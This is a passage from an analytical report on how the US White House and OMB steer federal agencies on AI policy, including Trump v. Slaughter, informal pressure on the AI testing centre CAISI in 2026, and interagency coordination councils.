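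OMB also gives the Chief AI Officer two jobs that fit together awkwardly, to "champion" the agency's AI goals and to decide which safeguards to waive. An officer whose success depends on getting software into use will not be the most sceptical judge of whether it is ready. OMB could instead rule on every waiver itself, but it would do so from a distance and with a small staff. If people read them, the public summaries are a reasonable compromise.

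### Whom the memorandum leaves out

M-25-21 does not cover AI that forms part of a *national security system*. The law defines this, roughly, as a system that handles classified information or that agencies use for intelligence, codebreaking, weapons or the command of military forces. Routine business systems such as payroll do not count, including those at the Pentagon. For the excluded systems, OMB refers readers to other policies, including a Defense Department directive on autonomous weapons.

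Intelligence agencies need not follow the minimum practices for any of their AI, though OMB encourages them to. The Defense Department does not have to inventory its individual uses of AI. Since Defense accounts for nearly all federal spending on AI contracts, OMB may well learn least about the most expensive systems.

Government-owned laboratories run by contractors, which include most of the Energy Department's national laboratories, are also exempt because the statutory definition of "agency" omits them. This exclusion probably matters little for the laboratories' tests of commercial models, because M-25-21 separately exempts basic research and the development of testing methods for general use.

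### Two later memoranda

In December 2025 OMB used the same chain to govern the content of AI models. Its Memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), carries out the president's July 2025 order on truthful and ideologically neutral models. New contracts for large language models must include terms on truthfulness and neutrality, and agencies had until 11 March 2026 to change their purchasing policies. The contracts should make compliance a condition of payment, so that an agency can end the contract if a vendor refuses to fix a violation.

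The agency must at least ask the vendor for its acceptable-use policy, model documentation, user resources and a way for users to report bad outputs. It may ask for more, such as results from the vendor's own bias tests. Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, criticises the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The text supports both criticisms. Agencies need only amend old contracts "to the extent practicable", although they should do so before using an option to extend one. National security systems are again exempt, and the memorandum expires after two years unless OMB decides otherwise.

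Six weeks later, OMB instead loosened central control over software security. Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) explains that a Biden-era rule had required agencies to obtain a standard form from software producers, vouching for their own security practices, before using certain products. Memorandum M-26-05, OMB's *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026), withdrew that requirement as burdensome and let each agency head decide what assurance to require. Agencies may still use the old form.

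M-26-05 does not mention AI, but it applies to AI products because they are software. A company that sells the same model to ten agencies could now face ten sets of security questions, but an agency with unusually sensitive data can ask better ones. OMB used its authority over agencies to return some decisions to them, and a later OMB director could take those decisions back with another memorandum.

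### What the closing clauses concede

Executive Order 14179 ends with the same few paragraphs that close nearly every executive order. They provide that nothing in the order impairs "the authority granted by law to an executive department or agency", or to its head. Agencies must carry out the order consistently with applicable law and "subject to the availability of appropriations". Under the final clause, the order creates no right that a person could enforce in court against the government.

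The clause on appropriations is there because the president cannot appropriate money. If he orders the national laboratories to test every new frontier model and Congress has not funded the tests, the Energy Department must either pay for them from a budget line that lawfully covers such work or wait. An agency that dislikes an order can use this clause to justify delay.

The reference to applicable law is useful to the president too, because it lets his lawyers defend an order that looks unlawful by arguing that it requires only lawful actions. Courts do not always accept this argument. In 2018 a federal appeals court ruled against a Trump order that threatened to withhold grants from cities that limited their cooperation with immigration officers. The government cited the order's promise to act consistently with law, but the court held that such a clause could not override the order's plain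 command.

Many statutes give a decision to "the Secretary" or "the Administrator". If an executive order has a clause leaving authority granted by law unimpaired, it is unclear whether the president may still tell that official what to decide.

### Overseer or decider

In *Presidential Administration* (2001), Elena Kagan defended a president's right to direct agency heads on regulation. She wrote it as a law professor after working in the Clinton White House, and is now a Supreme Court justice. Clinton had issued more than a hundred formal directives of this kind, far more than his predecessors, and often announced the results as his own achievements.

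Kagan argued that when a statute gives a power to a department head, courts should presume that Congress meant to let the president direct that official's decisions, unless the statute indicates otherwise. Her reason was that Congress knows the president chose the department head and can fire them. She did not claim that the Constitution requires presidential control, so Congress could always override the presumption. She also thought that presidential control had practical merits, because voters can see whom to hold responsible and a president can get a slow bureaucracy to act.

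Peter Strauss, an administrative lawyer at Columbia, took the opposite view in *Overseer, or "The Decider"?* (2007). He argued that Congress's choice of who makes a decision is part of the law that the president must faithfully execute. The Constitution lets a president demand written opinions from department heads about the duties of their offices, which suggests that those duties belong to them. On this view, the president may question department heads, argue with them and ultimately dismiss them, but he cannot make the decision for them.

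Strauss argues that whether a secretary must obey the president matters, even though a president who can fire her can usually get his way, because it affects how she behaves. A secretary who believes the decision is hers will hear the president out and then look at the statute and her staff's evidence, while one who believes she must obey has no reason to look further. Firing her is also difficult for the president, who must explain it publicly and get a successor through the Senate.

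In 2011 the head of the EPA, Lisa Jackson, was ready to tighten the limit on ozone in the air, a decision that the Clean Air Act gives to her office. President Obama asked her to withdraw the draft, and she did. Because she complied, it made no practical difference whether he could have ordered the withdrawal, as Kagan's view implies, or could only ask for it, as Strauss's does.

An official's refusal matters even when someone else carries out the order. In October 1973, President Nixon wanted to dismiss Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating him, but only the attorney general could do so. The attorney general resigned rather than dismiss Cox, and his deputy also refused and left. Robert Bork, the third in line, signed the dismissal that same evening, and the political damage helped end Nixon's presidency.

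Suppose Congress let the commerce secretary block the release of an AI model that CAISI found dangerous. A president who feared falling behind China might want the model released anyway. If Kagan is right, the president could direct the secretary to approve it unless the statute forbade this. If Strauss is right, the president would have to persuade or replace the secretary, and the testers' evidence would be more likely to be considered. Having to do this would also slow down a president who wanted to block a model over a complacent secretary's objections.

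If Kagan is right, it is odd that Congress sometimes names the president in one provision and a department head in another. Strauss's distinction depends on dismissal being difficult for the president, so it protects little under a president who dismisses people freely. The standard clause cannot settle the dispute, because Strauss can read it as an admission that the decision belongs to the secretary, and Kagan could reply that the secretary's authority was always subject to the president's direction.

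### Independent agencies after *Slaughter*

Kagan's presumption did not cover the independent agencies. She reasoned that Congress, by protecting their leaders from dismissal, had shown that it did not want the president to direct them. Executive Order 14215, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies*, which President Trump signed in February 2025, makes no such exception. Its stated policy, in the Environmental Law Institute's copy of the text, is "Presidential supervision and control of the entire executive branch".

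The order extends several older instruments to these agencies. According to National Law Review, they must now send their significant draft rules to OIRA, which previously reviewed only other agencies' rules. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Reins in Independent Agencies* (2025) lists monetary policy as the exception. OMB sets performance standards for the agencies' heads and reports on them to the president, according to George Mason University's *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies, Executive Order 14215* (2025). Fierce Healthcare's *FTC, SEC and other independent federal agencies must clear regulations* adds that OMB will adjust the agencies' apportionments, and that the president and the attorney general will decide how the agencies interpret the law.

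At first it was unclear what would happen to a commissioner who ignored all this. The Federal Trade Commission Act allowed the president to remove the commission's five members only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court upheld that protection in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), reasoning that the commission's work was partly legislative and partly judicial and that it held no executive power. In March 2025 Trump fired the two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging any of these causes. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and Slaughter sued.

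On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled against Slaughter in *Trump v. Slaughter*, overruling *Humphrey's Executor* by six votes to three. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to one president, and that anyone who uses part of it must answer to the president through the threat of removal. He counted the Federal Trade Commission's work as executive, including making binding rules, deciding cases against companies and suing them in federal court. He relied heavily on a 1789 debate in which the first Congress accepted that the president could remove department heads.

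Justice Sotomayor, in a dissent that Kagan joined, replied that the Constitution contains no clause on removal and that the historical evidence is far more mixed than the majority claimed. Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887. To counter the dissenters, the majority quoted Kagan's remark in a 2001 article that insulating an agency from the president tends to increase Congress's influence over it. It also quoted an older article by Strauss on the poor reasoning behind *Humphrey's Executor*.

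The Court held only that officials under the president's "general administrative control" must be removable at will, which is consistent with Strauss's view of the president as an overseer. It did not rule on who makes the decision while the official is still in office, and neither quotation concerns that question. But its reasoning goes further than the holding. Roberts writes that such officers exercise the president's power rather than their own, and this could easily be extended to let the president exercise the power himself. He would then have a constitutional right to do what Kagan had presented as a presumption about statutes.

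For AI policy, the ruling gives the White House more influence over companies without any new law. The Federal Trade Commission enforces about 80 statutes, and a president can now remove commissioners who disagree with him about whether to sue an AI developer. He gains no new legal powers over models, and the commission must still prove in court that a company treated consumers unfairly or broke another law it enforces.

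It is unclear how many other agencies this affects. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now fire the members of dozens of commissions at will. It lists as an open question whether the same is true of inferior officers and civil servants. If the president could fire these officials directly, he would no longer need to go through a department head to exercise authority over people such as CAISI's testers.

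The Federal Reserve, which supervises many banks and sets interest rates, has kept its protection for now. The Congressional Research Service reports that in *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court upheld the limits on removing the Federal Reserve's governors. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes a narrower ruling that the administration had failed to let Governor Lisa Cook argue her case. On either account, the president could not dismiss her as he had dismissed Slaughter.

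Congress can still limit what a president does with the commissions. It could take back some of their powers, or require a minimum number of members before a commission acts, which would let the Senate stall a commission by refusing to confirm nominees. It could also require a supermajority vote, so that decisions needed support from a member of the minority party. Each of these limits would make it harder for a commission to act quickly against a dangerous product. Justice Gorsuch pointed out in his concurrence that a president would probably veto a law that reduced the agencies' powers, so Congress might need a two-thirds majority in both houses to pass one.

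## Informal pressure: influence without a legal order

The power to dismiss commissioners, which the president gained in *Trump v. Slaughter*, will probably matter most when he does not use it. If a White House aide calls about a case against an AI developer but gives no order, a commissioner may lawfully ignore the call, but she will listen carefully if she knows that she can lose her job.

A request counts as informal pressure if the official could lawfully refuse it, whether or not it was put in writing. If a department head tells a subordinate over lunch to delay a report, that is an order, because the subordinate works for her. But if a White House adviser with no authority over the department asks for the same delay, that is pressure. If the adviser adds that the president wants it, the official has to guess whether this is true.

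### Channels

One channel is access to the leader. An agency's findings affect policy only if they reach a decision-maker, so people who can get into the Oval Office have influence over those who can't. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried that year about what Mythos, an Anthropic model skilled at cyberattacks, could do to the financial sector. He took this concern to the president's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, who did not usually deal with AI policy, and she helped reopen contact with Anthropic. CAISI had the government's best testers but no such access. Judging by Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, its evaluations seem to have had little effect when the administration restricted Anthropic's newest models.

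Calls from central staff are more direct. Transformer reports that Bessent and Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access to those models. Neither runs Commerce, but its secretary would expect Wiles to know what the president wanted.

Officials can also hint about budgets and posts. A budget examiner who asks whether a testing programme is "still a priority" will worry its director without making a threat. CAISI has particular reason to worry because an OMB official chairs the board of the fund that lends it part of its money. CAISI's funding this year is about $15 million, according to Transformer. Congress appropriated $10 million of that, and the rest is half of a two-year loan from the Technology Modernization Fund. No report suggests that OMB has used the loan as a threat.

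The centre can also influence agencies by reviewing their publications and testimony before release. OMB has long required agencies to get its approval for testimony to Congress. In 1989 its staff altered NASA scientist James Hansen's testimony on the dangers of global warming, and he told the senators they had done so. A reviewer can also hold up a finished report by not replying, which leaves the agency with no refusal to contest.

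Public scorecards rely on embarrassment and rivalry. From 2001, OMB under President George W. Bush graded departments red, yellow or green on how well they managed their staff, money and technology. Nearly all the first grades were red. A red grade did not itself cut a department's budget, but every secretary could see which colleagues were doing better.

### Persuasion and the threat behind it

The classic account of this kind of influence is *Presidential Power* (1960) by Richard Neustadt, a political scientist who had worked in the Truman White House. Neustadt argued that presidential power is mainly the power to persuade. Department heads answer to the president, but they also need the goodwill of congressional committees, their own staff and the people they serve. A president therefore gets his way by convincing them that what he wants is in their interest too.

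Neustadt thought that a president's orders work by themselves only in unusual conditions. The people who receive an order must be sure that the president himself has spoken, understand what he wants, have the means to do it, and accept his right to ask. It also helps if the order is public. Truman's seizure of the steel mills in 1952 ran into trouble before he lost in court. By Neustadt's account, Truman wanted his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to raise steelworkers' wages quickly, which would have pushed the companies to settle. Sawyer moved slowly, and before he acted, the Supreme Court barred any change in pay.

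Persuasion in this sense depends much more on officials' interests than on a president's charm. Officials do what a president asks because they want his support for a bill or a budget, and because they have seen what happened to people who crossed him.

Fritz Scharpf, a German political scientist, put more weight on the possibility of an order. He had studied officials in Germany's federal ministries, who settle most disputes by negotiating, and argued that they reach agreement partly because a minister or the cabinet could impose a decision if they failed. He called this negotiation in the *shadow of hierarchy*. In *The Shadow of Hierarchy and New Modes of Governance* (2008), Adrienne Héritier and Dirk Lehmkuhl applied the idea to industries that agree to police themselves because they expect legislation if they don't.

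Scharpf's view implies that persuasion should lose much of its force when no order can back it up, but on Neustadt's view a president still has influence as long as he has something the official wants.

In December 1965 the Federal Reserve raised interest rates against President Johnson's wishes. Johnson could not lawfully fire its chairman, William McChesney Martin, over a policy disagreement. He summoned Martin to his Texas ranch and berated him, but the increase stood. This seems to support Scharpf, but Neustadt could explain it just as well, because Martin wanted very little from Johnson.

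### A model of when agencies yield

A small model can combine the two views. The numbers in it are invented for illustration. Suppose an agency yields to a request when

*c* < *p* × *s* + *g*

where *c* is the cost of yielding, *s* is the size of the sanction for refusing, *p* is the chance that the sanction follows, and *g* is the value of the centre's goodwill.

Suppose the White House wants an agency to withhold a report. Withholding it would do the agency 4 units of harm, through lost credibility and unhappy staff, but would earn goodwill worth 1 unit. Publishing it would risk a sanction, perhaps the director's dismissal, that would do 10 units of harm. If the agency puts the chance of a sanction at 20 percent, the benefit of withholding is 3 units (0.2 × 10 + 1). That is less than the harm of 4, so the agency publishes. Above 30 percent, the benefit exceeds the harm (at 40 percent, for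 example, it is 5 units) and the agency withholds the report.

The shadow of hierarchy is *p* × *s*, the probability of a sanction times its severity. Without it, the agency would grant only favours that cost it less than 1, the value of the president's goodwill. A president who is good at the kind of bargaining Neustadt describes can make up for a weak threat. If goodwill is worth 3 instead of 1, the agency withholds the report even when the chance of sanction is 20 percent.

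The centre can also ask for less. If the agency loses only 2 units by withholding the report for a month, it yields at 20 percent. If officials keep extending the delay, the agency may eventually lose as much as it would from a permanent ban, but it never has to decide on the whole delay at once.

Dismissing one official as an example to others is another method that takes little effort, since officials in every agency who hear about it will think they are more likely to be punished themselves.

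The model treats an agency as one person who knows the odds. In practice the director risks dismissal while the staff suffer much of the damage to the agency's credibility, so the director may yield where the staff would have refused. Some officials will refuse almost regardless of the consequences, as Nixon's attorney general did. Others give in before anyone asks, which the political scientist Carl Friedrich called the rule of anticipated reactions. A count of known phone calls will therefore underestimate the centre's influence.

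### CAISI in 2026

CAISI should be easy to pressure. It has no permanent legal standing, so the commerce secretary can reorganise it without asking Congress, and its director does not need Senate confirmation. In 2026 the White House reportedly intervened in its work three times. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a June Wall Street Journal report reprinted by the Hindustan Times, describes all three interventions but relies mostly on unnamed "people familiar with the matter".

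In April, the White House abruptly asked Collin Burns to resign, days after he began leading CAISI. Burns had done research at OpenAI and Anthropic, and had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic shares to take the job. The Tom's Hardware article *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* cites a Washington Post report that White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic. Some officials connected the request with the administration's feud with the company, which the Pentagon had designated a supply-chain risk after it refused to loosen limits on the use of its models in autonomous weapons.

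The Commerce Department's account does not mention the White House. Writing for the Daily Signal, a conservative news site, Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that the department picked Chris Fall for the post while Burns was still onboarding. A Commerce official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to go another way.

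Both accounts could be true. White House staff may have asked Burns to leave, which had no legal force, and the department may then have made a legally binding appointment of someone else. Once the department would not back him, Burns had nothing to gain by refusing. The episode was much quicker than the formal route through the commerce secretary and the layers of officials below him, which suggests that White House staff can influence officials further down a department by calling them than they normally can through the chain of command.

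On 5 May, CAISI announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let it test their models before release. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, and developers frequently gave it models with their safeguards reduced or removed. The announcement disappeared from the government's website later that month, but a press-release site still has the text, titled *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* and issued by CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

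According to the Hindustan Times report, White House officials told CAISI to take the web page down while they finished the executive order on frontier models. Transformer attributes the removal to the Commerce Department, which gave no explanation. The agreements seem to have continued, since in July Asia Society still counted all three companies among those that let CAISI evaluate their models. An agency loses little by removing a web page, and the model predicts that even a weak threat will be enough to make it do so.

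President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Within about a week, administration officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies put the order into effect. CAISI kept testing models and sharing its results inside the government.

It is unclear what authority Cairncross had for this, since he does not run any part of the Commerce Department. The order does mention sharing results. Budd (2026), a letter from the Republican senator Ted Budd to Cairncross and the White House science adviser, summarises it as letting the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. But those assessments come from the new classified process, while CAISI had been publishing its own. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had the authority to order the halt. If he did, it was an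 ordinary instruction from a superior, but neither Hindustan Times nor Transformer names him as its source.

White House spokeswoman Liz Huston neither confirmed nor denied that Cairncross had stopped the reports. She told the Journal that the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort" and that Cairncross was doing excellent work.

Some officials told the Journal that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over testing, and that the order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Asia Society describes a "major power play" by Cairncross's office to lead on frontier models. He may also have had good security reasons. CAISI staff would struggle to tell whether a request like this served the president's policy or an adviser's ambitions, and Neustadt's first condition for an effective order was that people know the president has spoken.

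Members of Congress had no better information than newspaper readers. Budd wrote on 26 June about "reports" of the halt and cited the Journal. On 13 August, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked Lutnick to justify the change of leadership, the removed documents and the blocked reports (Khanna, 2026). He wanted answers by 1 September, and none seems to have become public. He also wrote that the White House ousted Fall, who left in July after about three months. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that departure as a resignation, so the claim of a second removal is weaker.

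### Did publication resume?

It partly resumed, for Chinese models. On 17 July, about five weeks after news of the halt, CAISI released NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers a model anyone can download and run. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as good at cyber tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which had come out five months earlier, and found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop software exploits.

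Six days later, NIST published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report with the British AI Security Institute on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, while the best American models got to step 28.5. The report came out a week after the model, so the approval process cannot have delayed it for long.

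Khanna cites press reports that CAISI no longer publishes what it learns about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the administration told it to do so "as appropriate" in the AI Action Plan of July 2025. CAISI's published summary on GLM-5.2 covers capabilities, safeguards and security but not censorship. Both July reports use American models mainly for comparison, whereas in 2024 the unit, under its earlier name, published joint British-American tests of individual models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

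NIST last updated the Kimi K3 report on 12 August. In November, the Associated Press stated that the center had stopped publishing, and ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) also carried the statement. Taken literally, it conflicts with the July reports, but it may well be true of the months since.

Budd's letter may have contributed to the July releases. Publication resumed three weeks after the letter. As a senator, Budd votes on budgets and nominees, and he sent copies to Wiles, Lutnick, Bessent and the head of the NSA. OpenAI had also been telling officials that CAISI mattered and asking them to give it more resources. But officials had presented the halt as temporary from the beginning, so it could have ended for reasons unrelated to Budd or OpenAI.

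The model fits these events, but it would fit almost any act of compliance, because nobody can observe the costs and threats that officials had in mind. CAISI's leaders had just seen a director leave within days, which should have raised their estimate of *p*, and they were being asked for a pause, which kept *c* low. But CAISI's staff might also have agreed that a pause was wise.

Refusals are more informative. The model predicts that officials will resist when an administration has little time left to punish them, and Stephen Hahn of the FDA refused to give up oversight of genetically modified farm animals when the administration had only days left.

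### Guidance without a sanction

The *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which the White House science office published in October 2022, is an example of informal pressure with very little threat behind it. It set out five principles for automated systems: they should be safe and effective, avoid discrimination, protect private data, tell people when and why a system affects them, and let people turn to a human instead. The document was non-binding and included a disclaimer that it did not constitute government policy.

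A year later, *Who Followed the Blueprint?* (Lage, Pruitt and Arnold, 2024) searched the public records of the 15 federal departments for mentions of the Blueprint and for work after its publication that matched at least one of its principles. Only five departments had mentioned it by name: Commerce, Labor, State, Treasury and Veterans Affairs. Twelve, including those five, had done matching work. The count of twelve is somewhat uncertain, because the study names only two departments without matching work, Interior and Transportation, and its conclusion says only Transportation lagged behind.

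Much of the departments' work that matched the Blueprint had other causes. The health department had already published an AI strategy in January 2021 and a guide to trustworthy AI that September. The Treasury appointed a Responsible AI Official in December 2022 under its plan for complying with Executive Order 13960, which President Trump had signed two years earlier. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 also gave every department a new reason to think about AI. Lage and colleagues conclude that the Blueprint had little or no effect across the departments.

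At Treasury, an order that a defeated president issued in his last weeks in office was still leading to appointments under his successor, while the successor's own guidance left few traces.

Public records are a poor way to detect informal influence, however. Lage and colleagues point out that officials who follow advisory guidance have no reason to say so in a document, and that finding out would take extensive interviews. Still, ten departments did not even advertise that they shared the president's priorities, which departments usually like to do.

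Under the model, a document backed by no sanction and little goodwill should produce only work that takes agencies almost no effort, such as projects already under way, and that is roughly what happened. But the comparison with CAISI does not isolate the effect of a threat, because officials asked CAISI to do one specific thing immediately, whereas the Blueprint offered general principles to the whole country. Arati Prabhakar, the president's science adviser, might have achieved more without threatening anybody if she had phoned each secretary with a specific request.

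Some of the Blueprint's ideas later became requirements. In 2024 OMB required agencies to notify people harmed by certain AI systems and to give them human review. M-25-21 keeps a weaker version of the review requirement.

### Is informality worth it?

The main argument for informal pressure is speed. Officials argued for months over Executive Order 14409, while the halt on CAISI's reports came within about a week of its signing. Speed matters when a new model appears every few weeks and nobody yet knows what the rule should be.

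There was also a good reason for a pause. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, criticizes the secrecy of the new testing process but accepts that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. Officials who had not yet decided what to classify could sensibly have asked CAISI to wait, and could then lift the pause without repealing anything. A private request also makes agreement easier, because it lets an agency head change course without a public defeat.

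Informal pressure mostly disadvantages people outside the conversation. The Freedom of Information Act gives the public access to existing records, so it does not cover a phone call that nobody noted down. Even the written results of informal arrangements can be hard to get. In August 2026, the non-profit Protect Democracy had to ask the Commerce Department for the text of a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, which an official had described as complete by August 1 (*Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight*, 2026). Hickok adds that the executive order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives GAO no role in checking the process.

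Informal requests are also hard to challenge in court. Courts generally review an agency's final action, and a request to hold back a report is not one. CAISI cannot sue the White House, and a security researcher who relied on CAISI's reports would struggle to find anything to challenge. Private parties who are pressured directly have somewhat better protection. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court allowed the National Rifle Association to sue a New York regulator who had allegedly pressured insurers to drop it.

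Informal pressure is easy to reverse, which is useful to the centre but makes it harder for others to plan. An adviser who lifts a halt in July can restore it in September, and the next adviser can ignore any promise the last one made by telephone.

Congress could reduce CAISI's exposure to such pressure. According to Transformer, the AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill in the House, would write the center into law and raise its funding to $20 million. This would lower *s* in the model, because no adviser could plausibly threaten to abolish the center. Its director would still have to take calls from the White House, and the bill would equally protect CAISI from a president who wanted it to be more cautious.

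Requiring CAISI to publish by a fixed deadline might help more. The Bureau of Labor Statistics announces the release dates of its monthly jobs figures in advance, as an OMB directive requires. In August 2025 President Trump fired its commissioner hours after a weak jobs report, yet the bureau released the next month's figures on the planned day. If CAISI had to list its finished assessments and publish at least a summary of each within 30 days of finishing it, outsiders would notice a missing report even if they never learned who had pressed CAISI to withhold it.

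## Coordinating councils, lead agencies and czars

A head of government can make a single request to a single agency by phone. But when a policy needs a dozen agencies to work together for years, someone also has to call meetings, follow up on commitments and settle disputes, and leaders rarely have time for this. Governments therefore give the job to coordinating councils, lead agencies or czars.

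An *interagency council* is a standing group of officials from several agencies. A *lead agency* takes charge of a matter that several agencies share. A *czar* is an official whom the head of government names to coordinate a policy across agencies, usually without command over them. A *temporary task force* resembles a council but has a particular job to finish. Agencies can also coordinate without a group by signing a *written agreement*, which American officials usually call a memorandum of understanding.

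The table gives the usual practice in Washington.

| Arrangement | Who convenes it | Who can break a deadlock | Money and staff | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interagency council | A central office, or Congress by statute | The centre, unless a statute provides for votes | Little money, staff on loan from members | Whatever the members will clear |
| Lead agency | The president or Congress | The lead agency within its own powers, otherwise the White House | Its own | Its own reports |
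| Czar | The president | The president | A small office | Through the White House |
| Temporary task force | The president or a department head | Whoever set it up | Little money, staff on loan | Up to whoever receives the report |
| Written agreement | The agencies that sign it | Their heads, then the White House | Each agency keeps its own | As the agreement provides |

Most councils cannot overrule a member agency, because the agency's powers come from Congress and the council has none of its own. Congress can give a council such powers, as it did when it created the Financial Stability Oversight Council after the 2008 crisis. That council can place a large non-bank financial firm under Federal Reserve supervision if two-thirds of its voting members, including the Treasury secretary, agree.

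Funding is a common weakness of coordinating councils. For decades, Congress has included a provision in its spending laws that stops agencies from jointly financing a council or similar group unless a statute allows it. Some management councils have an exemption. For the rest, one agency has to pay or the members have to lend staff.

A lead agency has a budget and staff, but the other agencies keep their powers. When a power line needs several federal permits, for example, one agency leads the environmental review and sets the timetable, but it cannot issue the other agencies' permits. If the agencies cannot agree on which should lead, the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, chooses.

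Some programmes have one leader in the White House and another in a department. Mondaq's *The Genesis Mission And State Attorneys General AI Task Force* describes a project that President Trump launched in November 2025 to build scientific AI models from federal data. The president's science adviser leads the project, but the laboratories and supercomputers belong to the Energy Department.

A few czars have some control over money. The director of the Office of National Drug Control Policy, often called the drug czar, has statutory authority to review other agencies' anti-drug budgets. In 1997 the director, Barry McCaffrey, refused to certify the Pentagon's anti-drug budget and asked for $141 million more. A czar without that authority would have had to take the complaint to the president.

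Written agreements between agencies work best when they are narrow in scope. In June 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission divided up antitrust investigations of the AI industry, with Justice taking Nvidia and the commission taking Microsoft and OpenAI. In 2002, they had tried to divide up whole industries. Senator Ernest Hollings, who helped set both agencies' budgets, objected to giving Justice authority over media mergers, and the agencies dropped the deal after about eleven weeks.

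### Negative and positive coordination

Agencies that meet regularly can still miss the best plan available to them. Fritz Scharpf explained this by distinguishing two kinds of coordination. In *negative coordination*, one agency drafts a plan and the others check it only for harm to themselves, and each can veto it. In *positive coordination*, the agencies consider all their options together and look for the combination that is best overall.

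Suppose a testing institute and an intelligence agency both want to know whether new AI models can hack into power stations. Under plan A, the institute tests the models alone and publishes its results. Under plan B, the two test together using secret material, and the institute publishes nothing. The invented figures below give each body's gain compared with doing nothing.

| Plan | Institute | Intelligence agency | Total |
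|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| B | −1 | 8 | 7 |

Under negative coordination, the institute proposes A, and the intelligence agency lets it through because the agency loses nothing by it. If the agency proposes B, the institute vetoes it to avoid losing 1. The government ends up with 3 when it could have had 7, even though both bodies acted reasonably.

Under positive coordination, the two agencies compare both plans and notice the extra 4. The intelligence agency might then lend the institute some engineers, leaving itself 5 worse off and the institute 5 better off. The institute would end up with 4 and the agency with 3, both more than under A. The centre could also order plan B, but only if it knew the figures, and the agencies know them best.

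The agencies have a reason to lie about their costs. If the institute claims that B would cost it 4 rather than 1, it can ask for more engineers. If both sides exaggerate, they may conclude that B is not worth having. Scharpf called this problem the *negotiator's dilemma*, because being candid helps people find a good deal but weakens their position when they divide the gains.

Positive coordination also takes far more work as the group grows. If ten agencies each have three options, they have 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations to compare, while negative coordination only requires each agency to read one plan. Large councils therefore tend to ask only whether anyone objects. This is still useful, because a privacy office, for example, may object to a plan that really would harm people.

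### The Chief AI Officers Council

The Chief AI Officers Council brings together the officials who oversee AI in their agencies. OMB convenes and chairs it. Because OMB also writes the memoranda that bind the members, it can settle most disputes about the government's own use of AI. The council does not carry out policy or control its members' budgets.

Denford and colleagues compare the council under two presidents. The Biden administration set it up in 2024, when agencies were mostly starting AI projects on their own. It wanted common inventories, review procedures and vocabulary so that agencies would move in parallel. Denford and colleagues call this "governance-led adoption". The Trump administration kept the council but shifted it to "adoption-led governance", in which members help each other remove obstacles and each agency moves at its own speed.

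Common safeguards are mostly rules about what agencies should avoid, which is close to negative coordination. Sharing working systems could be positive coordination, but only if agencies give something up to do it. For example, a department might drop its own fraud software because another department's is better and maintaining one system would save the government money.

Much of the evidence for the council's change of purpose comes from its membership. Denford and colleagues identify 17 members under Biden and nine under Trump, with the Trump group weighted towards cybersecurity and operations. They report that 89 percent of the Trump members had their previous job in government, compared with 19 percent of the Biden members. But they classified Biden's members by the job they held before joining the council, and Trump's by the job they hold now. Almost all members of a council of federal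 officials currently hold government jobs, so this difference in classification may have produced most of the gap.

The list of current members is also doubtful. It has only nine names, although OMB requires every agency to name a Chief AI Officer, and one of the nine, Jonathan Mayer, got his Justice Department post under Biden. Both lists include the secretary of state at the time, who presumably sends someone else to the meetings.

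Denford and colleagues also cite a shift in federal spending from planning contracts towards operational ones. Agencies would probably have bought more working systems as AI improved, even without a council. It would be more useful to know how often one member agency accepted another's test results, or cancelled a purchase after hearing about problems elsewhere.

### The Super Intelligence Force

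The council deals with how agencies use AI. The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October 2026, also deals with the companies that build AI. Jay Clayton chairs the force while remaining director of national intelligence, and it reports to Trump and Wiles.

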